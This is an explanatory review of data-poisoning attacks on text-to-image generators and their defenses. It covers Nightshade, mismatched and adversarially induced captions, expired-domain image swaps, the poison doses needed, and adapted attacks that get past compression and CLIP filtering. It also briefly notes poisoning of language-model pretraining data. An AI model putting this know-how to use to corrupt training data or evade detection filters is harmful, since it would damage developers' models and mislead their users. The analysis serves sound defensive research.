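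- The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data. Someone who poisons web images can only estimate it, for example from public collections.
- The attacker can remove clean examples as well as add poisoned ones. A person who posts images online can only add, and so may need more.
- The learner must actually learn from its data. If someone swapped two labels throughout the training set, its predictions would have to swap too.

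Under these conditions, the conjecture is that an attacker can reduce the chance of a correct prediction to that of a random guess. Wang and colleagues proved it for several special cases. In the simplest, the learner is given inputs already sorted into $k$ equally common groups and only has to match the groups with their names. This takes a number of examples proportional to $k$, so the lethal dose is proportional to $N/k$, the number of examples per group.

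That case resembles learning which word goes with which kind of picture. To apply the idea to a concept that appears in a fraction $f$ of captions, suppose a model needs $s$ pictures of it. It must then see about $n = s/f$ pairs from the whole collection to find that many. The tolerable dose becomes

$$\frac{N}{n} = \frac{fN}{s} = \frac{c}{s}$$

or the number of clean images of the concept divided by the number needed to learn it. This rises linearly with the clean images, as in the experiment by Shan and colleagues. The imitation thresholds that Verma and colleagues estimated for faces and styles suggest an $s$ of a few hundred. With $s = 300$, the dose would be around 2,000 for "dog" and 240 for "alien" in a set of 600 million pairs. Because of the unknown constant, only the comparison between concepts means much.

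Under the conjecture, a rare style with 3,000 clean images would have a dose of around ten poisons, and one with 600 images a dose of around two. When a model can barely imitate a style, a handful of poisons might be enough to disrupt it. But the practical minimum $p_0$ may be higher, since the conjecture assumes an ideal attack.

The conjecture sets an upper limit on how much poison any defense could withstand, and a model with no defense may fail at a much lower dose. The results for triggers therefore don't refute it. That limit may well rise as clean text accumulates, even though the models that Souly and colleagues trained without special protection continued to fail at 250 poisoned documents.

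Wang and colleagues also describe a defense that would come within a constant factor of the ceiling if the conjecture is true. The developer splits the training data into parts, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote, so each poison can affect only one classifier. The developer can use more parts if each classifier needs fewer examples. By changing how they varied the training images, the team trained classifiers that needed fewer examples, which doubled or tripled the number of poisons the defense could provably withstand, depending on the dataset. It is hard to see how image generators could use this method, since a vote can't combine several different pictures of a dog in the same way, and training many generators would be very expensive.

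### Whether poison grows with the web crawl

The calculations so far hold the number of poisons fixed while the training set grows, which is reasonable for one artist with a fixed number of pictures. But a larger crawl also visits more pages, and some of those will contain poison. If a crawler collects a random tenth of the web and later a random fifth, it gets about twice as many clean dog images and twice as many poisoned ones. The concept share doesn't change, so the extra data don't dilute the poison.

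Success then depends on the share of the web's pictures of a concept that are poisoned. By the 2 percent rule, an attack would succeed if roughly one in 50 were, however large the crawl became. For "dog", reaching that share is very unlikely without a huge campaign. It is much more plausible for a niche style whose pictures come mostly from a small community of artists who all use the same tool and agree on a destination concept.

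*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment injected into a web page has a 0.13 percent chance of ending up in a language model's training data. At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents would have to inject comments into about 190,000 pages, and the study gives a range of 100,000 to one million. At the same rate, getting 12,000 poisoned dog samples into a training set would take more than nine million attempts. Images go through different collection and filtering steps, so the real chance for them could be much higher or lower.

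The age of the training pictures could also affect the poison share. Pictures posted before Nightshade existed can't contain its poison unless someone replaces them, so older collections are mostly clean. Poisoned pictures would accumulate on recent pages, so a developer who updates a model only with those pages would train on a higher share of poisoned pictures for a targeted concept than one who mixes old and new data.

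## What recaptioning does to poisoned images

A picture of a cat captioned as a dog can corrupt what a model learns about the word "dog" only if the false caption is used in training. Since 2023, most developers of large image generators have replaced many of the captions they collect from the web with text from a vision-language model, a program that describes images. This practice, called recaptioning, was meant to make generators follow prompts better, but it also changes which poisoning attacks work.

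### Why developers replaced web captions

Web captions usually come from alt text, which often doesn't describe the picture. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh and colleagues), OpenAI's report on DALL-E 3, shows a photograph of a bathtub whose caption advertises a plumbing shop and one of a jar of rhubarb captioned "23 (19 of 30) 1200". Even accurate captions tend to name the main subject and omit the background and the number, position and color of the objects.

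The team built a captioner from a language model that receives CLIP's encoding of an image. They fine-tuned one version to write short captions about the main subject and another to write long descriptions. Then they trained three identical generators on the same images, one with only web captions, one with 95 percent short machine captions, and one with 95 percent long ones. Both models trained on machine captions had slightly higher CLIP alignment scores on ordinary captions and markedly higher scores on long descriptions. In a second test, scores rose as the share of machine captions increased from 80 to 95 percent, and the team dropped a 65 percent mix midway because it was so far behind. DALL-E 3 used 95 percent machine captions. The remaining 5 percent were meant to keep the model from depending on patterns in the machine captions, such as always starting with "a". *A Picture is Worth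 a Thousand Words* (2023) also reports better images from a Stable Diffusion model trained on rewritten captions.

Esser and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 on an even mix of web and machine captions, because a model trained only on machine captions might forget concepts that the captioner doesn't know. On GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the requested objects in the requested arrangement, the overall score rose from 43 percent with web captions alone to 50 percent with the mix. Scores for giving each object its own color rose from 12 to 25 percent and for positioning from 6.5 to 18 percent, but the score for drawing a single object fell from 95 to 94 percent. The web captions had apparently already taught the model what single objects look like, which is the knowledge an attack on "dog" corrupts. *Efficient Scaling of Diffusion Transformers for Text-to-Image Generation*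 (2024) likewise found that an even mix of original and long machine captions beat the originals alone.

### Current practice

*On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the documentation of 13 popular generators. It found no information about the captions of three (Stable Diffusion XL, Lumina-T2X and FLUX). Of the other ten, the two oldest used web captions, and the eight from DALL-E 3 onward used machine captions. Six of those eight used a captioner that anyone can download.

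More recent reports continue the pattern, and *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, describes machine captioning as the industry standard. But some developers still keep web text:

- According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), the training data contain some pairs with web captions, some with machine captions and some with a fusion of the two. The developers keep web captions because they supply names, such as those of plants and cartoon characters, that machine captions often lack.
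- The developers of *Z-Image* (2025) write tags, short phrases and long descriptions for every image they select for pre-training. They also discard pairs whose web caption fits the image poorly.
- The *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes captions of about 30 to 1,000 words. Separate programs read any text in the picture and identify characters, landmarks and brands, and the developers keep an image only if the caption agrees with those findings.
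- *Seedream 2.0* (2025) adds special captions about style, color and composition.

Long machine captions make common objects less sparse because they mention things like a dog in the corner of a picture. An artist's name may become rarer, since a captioner that doesn't recognize the painter will write something like "an oil painting of a harbor". Shan and colleagues counted words in web captions, so the word frequencies they reported could be far off for a recaptioned training set.

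### Mismatched captions mostly disappear

A captioner works from the image, so if a developer replaces every caption, mismatched-caption poison becomes ordinary clean data about cats.

With a mixture, some of the poison survives. Suppose the training program uses the original caption a fraction $o$ of the time. Then $p$ mismatched pairs do roughly the work of

$$p_{\text{effective}} = o\,p$$

pairs. A thousand of them would count as 500 in the even mix of Stable Diffusion 3 and as 50 in the mix of DALL-E 3. The clean pictures of dogs lose almost nothing, because the captioner calls them dogs too. At DALL-E 3's ratio, an attacker would therefore need 20 times as many pairs as before. For "dog" in a training set of 600 million, the earlier estimate of 265,000 pairs would become 5.3 million, and that is before any filter removes pairs whose web captions don't fit.

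The protection is much weaker for names missing from the captioner's output. If the captioner never produces "Gustav Adolf Mossa", the image model learns that name only from the surviving web captions. Recaptioning removes clean and poisoned pairs in equal proportion, so the poison's share of the concept's pairs stays the same. Developers keep web captions largely to cover such names, which leaves some of the sparsest concepts most exposed to mismatched pairs.

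Fused captions might also keep false words from the alt text. Qwen-Image's developers describe filters that remove mismatched pairs from the group with plain web captions, but they mention no such check for the fused group. Whether a false word survives would depend on what the software does when the alt text and the picture conflict.

### Nightshade images keep their captions

A feature-space poison such as a Nightshade image already has an accurate caption. A captioner uses a different encoder from the generator's, so it normally describes an altered image of a dog as a dog, and the new caption still contains the word the attacker targeted.

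Shan and colleagues tested recaptioning with 300 poisons per concept. They used BLIP, a captioning model from 2022, to write new captions for every training image, clean or poisoned. BLIP's captions for the poisoned images often named the poisoned concept or a related one. The attack's success rate fell by less than 6 percent, both in the model trained from scratch and in Stable Diffusion XL.

However, the test might have missed a substantial loss of strength. If recaptioning had made each poisoned image a third weaker, 300 would still have been as effective as 200, which was enough for over 90 percent success in Stable Diffusion XL. A test with 50 poisoned images would have been more informative.

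BLIP also writes much shorter captions than current captioners do. A plain BLIP caption is probably close to Nightshade's original captions, which center on the poisoned concept. In a description of several hundred words, "dog" is one word among many, which might weaken its association with the poisoned image. Long machine captions could also strengthen the clean data. Betker and colleagues suggest that recaptioning works as a kind of averaging, and if Nightshade's advantage comes from clean data being scattered, more uniform clean captions should reduce it. The BLIP test can't show whether either effect occurs.

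A captioner that made the same mistake as the generator's encoder would be a good defense. It would describe the altered dog as a cat, so the caption would match the encoding and the model would learn nothing false from the pair.

Wu and colleagues accept that Nightshade survives recaptioning. Its poisons also seem to work on generators other than the one they were made for, with average success of about 83 percent in transfer tests by Shan and colleagues, although Wu and colleagues expect them to have little effect there.

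### Making the captioner write the false caption

A captioner's mistakes carry over to the generator trained on its captions. DALL-E 3's captioner often made up a species for a drawing of a flower, and it either made up or omitted the species of birds. Betker and colleagues report that these errors make DALL-E 3 unreliable at drawing specific species. An attacker can cause similar errors deliberately.

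To make a model draw statues for the word "cat", Wu and colleagues start with a picture of a statue. They alter it slightly so that the captioner's image encoder represents it much as it would a picture of a cat. The captioner then writes a caption about a cat, and the generator trains on a mismatched pair, a picture that still looks like a statue with a caption about a cat. The attacker needs to know about the captioner but doesn't need to know anything about the generator.

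The team tested three public captioners, LLaVA, xGen-MM (also called BLIP-3) and CogVLM, with 25 pairs of concepts drawn from the 100 most common in each of two image collections. They counted an attack as successful only if the caption named the poisoned concept, left out the destination concept and matched a picture of the poisoned concept better than one of the destination concept. Attacks succeeded 71 to 73 percent of the time on images from LAION-Aesthetic and 89 to 93 percent of the time on Photo-Concept-Bucket, a collection of detailed photographs. The team thinks the plain backgrounds common in LAION-Aesthetic leave less room to hide the changes.

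Most of these tests used an instruction to write a caption of at most twenty words. For CogVLM, the team also tried four other instructions, including one to write the most detailed caption possible. The false captions fitted the attacker's intended picture about equally well with every instruction, so longer captions alone don't appear to stop the attack.

*CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) showed that an attacker can fool a captioner without tailoring the changes to each image. A single pattern covering seven of the 577 patches into which BLIP divides an image, about 1.2 percent of its area, made BLIP produce a chosen caption 94 to 96 percent of the time. The attacker had full access to BLIP, and the tests used sets of only 50 images. Parekh didn't train an image generator on the captions. A developer might also detect a repeated pattern more easily than changes that differ between images.

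### Training generators on the false captions

Wu and colleagues continued training three finished generators on 12,500 pairs, including 125 poisons for each of 25 concepts. With CogVLM as the captioner and the detailed photographs, the attack success rate, measured with CLIP, was 95 percent for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 94 percent for Stable Diffusion XL and 99 percent for FLUX. Across all the captioners and both collections, the rate for Stable Diffusion 2.1 ranged from 88 to 98 percent. FLUX has a newer transformer design, so its result is some evidence that recent designs are no safer from false captions than older ones.

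The team also varied the number of poisons per concept in Stable Diffusion 2.1:

| Poisons per concept | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 25 | 58% |
| 50 | 82% |
| 75 | 87% |
| 100 | 89% |
| 125 | 95% |

The attack succeeded 97 percent of the time against one model trained from scratch with the Stable Diffusion 1.5 architecture and captions from LLaVA. The training set of about 500,000 image-caption pairs included 500 poisoned images for each of 25 concepts.

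The 3,125 poisons in the continued training made up 25 percent of the data, and the 12,500 in the from-scratch run made up 2.5 percent. These shares are very high, so some failures may reflect general damage to the model rather than the poison aimed at the particular word. However, the team reports that the images often showed the destination concept, which general damage wouldn't explain. The success rates are also based on only ten images per concept.

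These training runs used only poisoned images that the captioner had already miscaptioned. An attacker who wanted 125 false captions would need to get about 137 images into the training set if the captioner miscaptioned 91 percent of them, or about 174 if it miscaptioned 72 percent.

In Stable Diffusion 2.1, miscaptioning poisons had higher success rates than ordinary mismatched pairs made from the same pictures. The difference averaged about six percentage points and appeared in all six combinations of captioner and collection. Wu and colleagues suggest that the altered pictures make the weights change more, and they measured a higher training loss on them. The advantage was only one point in Stable Diffusion XL, and in FLUX the mismatched pairs did one point better, but these success rates were so close to 100 percent that a real difference would be hard to see.

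A miscaptioning poison survives recaptioning but seems roughly as strong as a mismatched pair, and far weaker than a Nightshade image. Spoiling "dog" in a full-size training set would therefore still take something like 265,000 false captions, and more if recaptioning adds clean mentions of dogs. In practice, this attack mainly threatens rare concepts and updates on small datasets.

### Captioners the attacker cannot inspect

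In the attacks above, the attacker had a copy of the captioner. Under 1 percent of the basic attack's images fooled a captioner they were not made for. Wu and colleagues then built a stronger version that, without access to any of the three captioners tested, fooled LLaVA 73 percent of the time, xGen-MM 81 percent and CogVLM 19 percent.

The researchers also tried the stronger version on two commercial services. Microsoft's captioner made the intended error on 42 percent of the altered images, and Google's on 45 percent. They then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on images that had fooled each service, and the attack succeeded 82 percent of the time with Microsoft's captions and 73 percent with Google's. The paper's abstract cites success of "over 73%" against commercial captioners, but that figure refers to the generators trained afterwards.

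The team ran these tests on the four concept pairs that had worked best earlier, so a typical pair might work less well. They reported the problem to both companies, and Microsoft replied that it had no security impact.

### Defenses and adapted attacks

A developer can give the captioner a degraded copy of each picture and train the generator on the original. Wu and colleagues tested three ways of degrading the copies, using CogVLM, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the same four pairs of concepts. They then adapted the attack, assuming the attacker knew exactly what the developer was doing. The table gives the share of poisons that received the false caption and the success rate in the trained generator.

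| Treatment of the copy | False captions, basic attack | Success, basic attack | False captions, adapted attack | Success, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 4% | 89% | 94% |
| Blur | 11% | 9% | 42% | 76% |
| Added noise | 26% | 58% | 63% | 86% |

JPEG compression takes very little compute and completely stopped the basic attack, but it hardly affected the adapted one. Most of these success rates are close to what we would expect from the dose table, given the number of false captions. If the team again supplied 125 images per concept, about 33 of the basic attack's captions were still false after noise was added. The attack's success rate with noise was 58 percent, the same as with 25 poisons. So a defense that blocks three quarters of the false captions may still leave enough to spoil a word during a small update.

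A developer can also filter the finished image-caption pairs. In tests where each filter was set to discard 5 percent of clean pairs, a filter for image quality removed 6 percent of the poisoned pairs, one for caption quality removed 1 percent, and one for unusually high training loss removed 45 percent. A filter that used CLIP to compare each image with its caption removed all of them. Against the adapted attack, the CLIP filter removed 6 percent, hardly more than the share of clean pairs it discarded. Against the stronger attack on unknown captioners, it removed only 13 percent.

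These comparisons would help only if developers applied them to machine captions. Qwen-Image's and Z-Image's developers describe alignment filters for web captions, and a picture of a statue with a wrong machine caption could pass those filters because its alt text is accurate. HunyuanImage 3.0's developers check the machine captions against what other programs detect in the picture, so an attacker would probably have to fool those programs too. However, the programs look for named characters, landmarks and brands, and might detect nothing in a picture of an ordinary cat.

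DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to remove hidden changes from a picture, worked even against the adapted attack and cut false captions to 1.7 percent. It also made the captions of clean pictures worse, lowering their average alignment score from 0.31 to 0.24. More than a quarter of the dataset would fall below 0.2, a common cutoff for discarding pairs. Purifying 50,000 images took over 26 days on one older graphics card, and at that rate 600 million images would take more than 850 years. Newer hardware would be much faster. Wu and colleagues used an unmodified purifier built for ImageNet, so a purpose-built one might damage the captions less.

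Another option is to run several captioners on each image, as Nvidia did for its generator SANA. Wu and colleagues combined their three captioners and used CLIP scores to choose among the captions. When the choice was as random as their setup allowed, the adapted attack got its false caption into 38 percent of the pairs, about what one would expect if it had fooled only one of the three captioners, but the generator still failed 60 percent of the time. When the system always chose the highest-scoring caption, it chose the false one 99 percent of the time, and the generator's failure rate was 84 percent.

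These tests don't capture the advantage developers gain from choosing a captioner after the attacker, who can't know which one they will use, has published the altered pictures. Developers can recaption the whole collection years later with a model that didn't exist when the attacker made the poison. The results for unknown captioners suggest that this would almost entirely defeat the basic attack. The stronger attack's success would probably vary widely, since CogVLM misread 19 percent of its images and xGen-MM misread 81 percent. However, many developers use the same few public captioners. *JoyAI-Image*, for example, uses one from the Qwen family, according to *Visual Generation in the New Era*, and neither Wu and colleagues nor Parekh tested any captioner from that family.

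## Data collection, filtering and curated training sets

A poisoned image can affect a model only if a crawler finds it, the developer's software downloads and keeps it, and it ends up in a stage of training where it can do damage. Recaptioning along the way stops most images with mismatched captions, but not Nightshade images.

### Access through expired domains

Many public image collections provide only links to images. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of web addresses and captions, and anyone who wants the pictures has to download them from the original sites. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed how an attacker could exploit the delay between listing an image and downloading it, by buying domains that owners had let lapse and putting new pictures at the old addresses.

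The team found that 0.71 percent of the images in LAION-400M, and 1.51 percent of those in COYO-700M, another large collection, were hosted on expired domains. Buying enough of these domains to control 0.01 percent of either dataset, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M, would have cost at most $60 a year. The team bought a few domains and counted the requests for images without serving any. They estimated that they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

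The buyer of a domain can't change the captions, because they are part of the published list. The team followed this restriction in their attack on CLIP by choosing suitable captions in LAION-400M and swapping only the pictures in their own copy. With 1,000 poisoned images, the attack succeeded in 60 percent of attempts. In a second test, also with 1,000 swapped pictures, the team made Stable Diffusion's safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe in more than 90 percent of attempts.

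A common word is harder to target than a single picture. If "dog" is as frequent in LAION-400M as in LAION-Aesthetic, about 400,000 captions mention dogs, and the 2 percent rule would require about 8,000 poisoned samples. Someone who bought every expired domain would control only about 2,900 of the dog pictures, assuming expired sites show dogs as often as other sites do. A painter whose work appeared mainly on one abandoned site would be much easier to target.

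Carlini and colleagues searched Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M for signs that someone had already done this, and found none.

### What hashes can verify

The team proposed that datasets include a cryptographic hash for each picture, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Six of the ten datasets they studied now do this. The team also added a hash-checking option to the most popular download tool, which accounted for about three quarters of the requests they received. But three datasets that appeared in 2023, after the first version of the study, have no hashes.

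A strict hash check would also discard many harmless pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in the original Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize or recompress pictures, which changes the hash just as an attack would. A looser comparison would accept such changes, but an attacker could design poisoned pictures to pass it.

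A matching hash shows only that the picture hasn't changed since the maintainers recorded the hash. A Nightshade image that was already online by then would pass. A company that crawls the web itself has no earlier copy to compare with. Hashes therefore protect against someone who buys an expired domain and replaces its pictures, but not against someone who posts poisoned pictures and waits for a crawler to collect them.

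### Filters that look for poison

After collecting images, a developer can look for poisoned image-text pairs. Shan and colleagues tested several filters on sets of 300 Nightshade images per concept. They assumed that the developer knew the attacker's method and had the model used to make the poisoned images.

One filter runs a clean model on every image-caption pair and discards those with the highest training loss. An alignment filter discards pairs whose caption fits the image poorly. A third discards pairs that would change the model's weights in an unusual way. The team set each filter to discard about 10 percent of clean pairs. In the table, precision is the share of discarded pairs that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned pairs that the filter discarded.

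| Filter | Type of poison | Precision | Recall | Poisons needed, compared with no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High training loss | Nightshade | 73% | 47% | 1.7 times |
| Image-text alignment | Nightshade | 63% | 47% | 1.7 times |
| Image-text alignment | Mismatched captions | 91% | 89% | 8 times |
| Unusual gradients | Nightshade | not reported | under 32% | under 1.3 times |

The last column is a calculation from the team's figures. If a filter discards a fraction $r$ of the poisons and a fraction $f$ of the clean pairs, the attacker needs

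$$k = \frac{1-f}{1-r}$$

times as many poisons to restore the original ratio of poisoned to clean pairs. For "dog" in a training set of 600 million pairs, the alignment filter would raise the estimate for mismatched captions from 265,000 to over two million. The estimate for Nightshade would rise only from 12,000 to about 20,000.

Precision would be lower in practice than in these tests. The reported figures imply that the test sets had roughly one to three clean pairs for every poison. In a training set of a million pairs with 300 poisons, a filter with the same error rates would discard 141 poisons and about 100,000 clean pairs, so its precision would be 0.14 percent. Many of those clean pairs would be unusual pictures, which Shan and colleagues think a model needs to handle rare cases.

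Ding and colleagues found an even worse trade-off when filtering by CLIP score. A developer would have to discard 21 percent of the clean data to remove half of the poisons.

Shan's team suggests that the alignment filter does poorly on Nightshade images because its image encoder learns to match pictures with text, so it responds mostly to what a picture shows. The generator's encoder, by contrast, has to preserve enough fine detail to rebuild the picture. A developer might be able to train an alignment model that detects the same changes as the generator's encoder, but the team left that for later work.

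### Why removing half the poisons changed little

Removing everything the loss filter flagged lowered Nightshade's success rate by less than 5 percent, and the alignment filter lowered it by less than 4 percent. The filters left 159 of the 300 poisons, still enough for the attack to work. In another test on Stable Diffusion XL, the attack succeeded 97 percent of the time with 300 poisons, 96 percent with 200 and 85 percent with 100. Cutting 300 poisons to 159 therefore lowers the success rate only a little, but a filter that cut 200 to 100 would lower it more.

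So the drop in success was small partly because the attacker started with 300 poisons. If the attacker had started with 50, the same filters would have left about 26. A filter that removes half the poisons could determine whether an attack succeeds against a large model trained from scratch, where the attacker may struggle to place enough of them.

### Watching for a sudden rise in one word

A developer could also check whether some word has become suspiciously common. Shan and colleagues compared random samples of 500,000 image-caption pairs from LAION-5B. More than 19 percent of concepts differed in frequency by over 30 percent between two samples. Adding 300 poison samples to the from-scratch model's data changed the frequency of over 91 percent of the poisoned concepts by less than 30 percent. A check that flags changes above 30 percent would therefore miss most attacks and raise many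 false alarms.

That result also helps explain why mismatched pairs succeeded. If adding 300 poisoned pairs raises a concept's frequency by less than 30 percent, the concept must already have had more than 1,000 clean pairs. More than nine in ten concepts therefore had at least that many, and under the proportional baseline, 500 mismatched pairs would spoil at most a third of the images generated for them. The measured rate was 77 percent. A few very rare concepts can't account for that gap, so the poisoned pairs probably did have more influence than their share of the data would give them.

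Frequency monitoring should work much better for small updates, although the reported test covers only the model trained from scratch. An update of 50,000 to 100,000 pairs would normally contain 50 to 100 captions that mention dogs. A hundred poisons would double or triple that number, which would almost never happen by chance. News or a change of sources might cause a similar rise, but the developer would still know which word to test. In a full training set with 600,000 clean dog captions, 12,000 poisons would add only 2 percent, which would be impossible to notice by monitoring frequency.

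### LightShed

LightShed learns to recognize the traces that particular tools leave in a picture, whereas the filters above look for signs that any poisoned data might show. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method identified 99.98 percent of Nightshade images and wrongly flagged none of the clean ones. It can also remove the changes a tool made, so that a developer can train on the picture normally.

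At that detection rate, only one poisoned picture in 5,000 would get through. An attacker who needed 12,000 poisoned dog pictures in a full training set would have to get the crawler to collect 60 million, a hundred times the number of clean dog pictures. Even if the actual false alarm rate were 0.01 percent, a developer would lose only 60,000 of 600 million pictures.

The same trained LightShed model also detects other protection tools, including Glaze. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), LightShed still works on images that have several protections or were moderately edited after being protected.

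However, LightShed's project page describes it as a detector of known techniques that learns from public examples. A new tool that leaves different traces might evade it until someone trained LightShed on that tool's output, which developers wouldn't have if an attacker kept the tool private. The researchers share their code only on request and for research, so the published result doesn't show that any company uses LightShed. A large developer could probably build something similar, since Nightshade is free to download.

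Purifiers such as DiffPure are also slow, because a developer has to run the whole dataset through them (Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, 2025, *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*). The study covered textual inversion, which teaches a trained model one new concept from a few pictures. JPEG compression alone didn't make poisoned pictures usable for this method, but compression combined with two changes to the training did. A developer with a reliable detector could clean only the flagged pictures or discard them.

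Shan and colleagues argue that detection still serves artists' purpose, but this is true only if developers discard the images they detect. If developers remove the artist's changes and keep the image, the artist has neither harmed the model nor kept the work out of it.

The Nightshade team doesn't appear to have published a reply to LightShed. In November 2026, Glaze's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, the home page of the team's tools, mentioned an update that made Glaze resist an earlier attack, but didn't mention LightShed. The team has responded to such work before, testing the code of other researchers' tool for removing Glaze and reporting several limitations in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023). The team concedes, in a passage that The American Genius quotes, that Nightshade is "unlikely to stay future proof over long periods of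 time".

An update to Nightshade would help only pictures that artists haven't yet posted. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) points out that the person protecting a picture has only one chance. Developers can wait and use later detectors on pictures that have already been posted. If they trained on newly posted work, though, they would still have to keep up with new protection tools.

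### Curated collections

Developers also choose training data for reasons unrelated to poisoning, such as copyright or image quality. Some of these choices reduce a model's exposure to poisoned data, while others barely affect it.

Training only on licensed pictures keeps out poison posted on the open web. An attacker would have to supply pictures to the licensing agency, which would probably know who had sent them. But licensed collections tend to be smaller than web crawls, so an attacker who did get in would need fewer poisoned pictures. In a set of 50 million pictures with the usual share of dogs, the attacker would need 1,000 under the 2 percent rule, instead of 12,000.

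Deduplication stops an attacker from posting one poisoned picture a thousand times. It does little against a thousand different photographs, each altered separately.

Filters for resolution and aesthetic quality probably don't single out poisoned images, since the image-quality filter that Wu and colleagues tried on miscaptioning poisons hardly did. With Nightshade, such filters could even raise the share of poisoned images, because many of its users are artists whose work should score well. If a filter kept half of the artists' dragon images and a tenth of everyone else's, the ratio of poisoned to clean dragon images could rise fivefold.

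A quality score can also go out of date. LAION-Aesthetics draws almost all its pictures from a larger LAION list, according to Carlini and colleagues. The scores describe the pictures that were online at the time of scoring, and someone who later bought the domain hosting a picture could replace it with anything. To catch the change, the developer would have to run the filter again on the downloaded files.

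Attackers can't directly add images to a training set that a developer generates with another model. But if that model is poisoned and draws cats for "dog", using the prompts as captions would pass the error to the new model. Writing new captions from the images would correct most of the mismatches.

### Small sets for final training

Developers may finish training on a much smaller set of carefully chosen pictures. Each concept then has very few images, which sounds dangerous, since small updates are where Nightshade did so well. But selection also removes poisons. If a developer picks $M$ pictures at random from a pool of $N$ that contains $p$ poisons, the expected number in the final set is

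$$p_{\text{final}} = p\,\frac{M}{N}$$

If a pool of 600 million pictures contains 12,000 poisoned pictures of dogs, a final set of 100,000 chosen at random would contain about two of them, along with about 100 clean pictures of dogs. The ratio of poisoned to clean pictures is the same as in the pool, but two pictures are probably too few to teach the model anything. The attacker would need 300,000 in the pool to get 50 into the final set by chance. A small set selected from a large pool is therefore harder to poison than an equally small update from recently crawled pages, where an attacker might supply a large share of the pictures of one concept.

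Rebalancing, as in JoyAI-Image, works in a similar way. If the developers randomly remove images from a common category such as dogs, they remove poisoned and clean images at the same rate. The attacker would gain only if the selection favored poisoned images.

Human selection of training images offers limited protection against poisoning. A reviewer will notice a cat captioned as a dog, but a dog image altered with Nightshade still looks like a dog and so appears to match its caption.

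A small clean set may not repair a model that is already poisoned, since even 200,000 random clean image-text pairs did little to repair a single poisoned word. A final training set with about 100 pictures of dogs would probably do little better, unless those pictures influenced the model much more than ordinary ones.

### Going back to a clean model

A developer who discovers the damage after training can return to a copy of the model saved before the poison was introduced. If the poison came in a small update, the developer loses little more than that update. If it was in the data for a model trained from scratch, there may be no usable clean copy, and the developer would have to start again.

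Ding and colleagues tried to repair a poisoned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. An update of 50,000 image-text pairs, 20,000 of them poisoned, had damaged the model across many concepts. Only 57 percent of its images matched their prompts, compared with 90 percent for the clean model. Training on 5,000 clean pairs raised this to 66 percent and 10,000 raised it to 70 percent, but 30,000 raised it to only 73 percent. They concluded that going back to the last clean copy is probably more efficient. Damage to a single known word may be easier to repair.

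Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training examples without retraining the model. Shan and colleagues judged it impractical for image generators because the methods didn't scale to such large models. Later research also found that unlearning often fails to undo poisoning even in much smaller models.

*MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on a small image classifier whose owner had already identified all the poisoned data. Three of the methods tested could undo the effect of false labels but left hidden triggers working. This is slightly encouraging, because the attack on "dog" is closer to false labeling than to a hidden trigger. *Position* (2026), a paper about how researchers use the term "unlearning" for language models, cites less encouraging tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues. Across several types of attack and model, existing methods often failed to remove the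 poisoned behavior.

A developer usually won't know all the poisons. *Potion* (2024) reports that established unlearning methods fail when some poisons remain undiscovered, with only one earlier method showing limited success. Retraining from scratch has the same problem, because the remaining poisons teach the new model the same false association. The method in *Delta-Influence* (2024) needs only the trained model and one example of the poisoned behavior. For an image generator, that example might be a prompt for a dog that produces a cat, but tracing it back through hundreds of millions of pairs would be a much larger task.

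Shan's judgment about unlearning therefore still looks right for large image generators. Better detection has done more than unlearning to make recovery practical. A developer who used the loss filter before retraining the model would miss 53 percent of the Nightshade images, but one who used LightShed would miss almost none. Ding and colleagues mention methods that edit or erase a single concept by changing a finished generator's weights, which would take much less computation than retraining, but they didn't test whether such an edit could restore a poisoned word's original meaning.

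## Spread of the damage to related concepts

Poisoning one concept can also damage related concepts that the attacker didn't target, which Shan and colleagues call bleed-through. Sometimes the damage reaches near-synonyms. An attack on "dog" also damages pictures of puppies and huskies, so restoring the meaning of "dog" might not fully repair the model. The damage can also reach concepts that people associate with the poisoned one but describe in very different words. After an attack on "fantasy art", for example, a model may fail to imitate the fantasy painter Michael Whelan.

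### Damage by distance in wording

Shan and colleagues poisoned concepts in Stable Diffusion XL and tested about 2,000 other concepts each time. They grouped these other concepts by how far each word's text encoding is from that of the poisoned concept. The table shows the share of images that CLIP classified as wrong.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | 100 poisons | 200 poisons | 300 poisons |
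|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3.0 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3.0 to 6.0 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6.0 to 9.0 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9.0 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

With 100 poison samples, the concepts nearest to the poisoned concept failed almost as often as it did. For concepts at distances beyond 9.0, the failure rate was 5 percent, about the same as for a clean model. Adding more poison samples mostly affected concepts at middle distances. Tripling the number of samples raised the failure rate by 33 percentage points for concepts at distances between 6.0 and 9.0, compared with 12 points for the poisoned concept, which was already failing most of the time.

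The damage is local, since only about 70 of the 2,000 concepts lie within a distance of 9.0 of the poisoned concept. But if every concept normally fails 5 percent of the time, poisoning adds about 26 times as many failures across those 70 neighbors combined as it does for the poisoned concept itself.

### Whether a good husky could count as a failure

These percentages depend on what counts as a wrong picture of a husky. The classifier's list of 121 labels includes "dog" but no breeds. Shan and colleagues don't explain how they scored the other 2,000 words.

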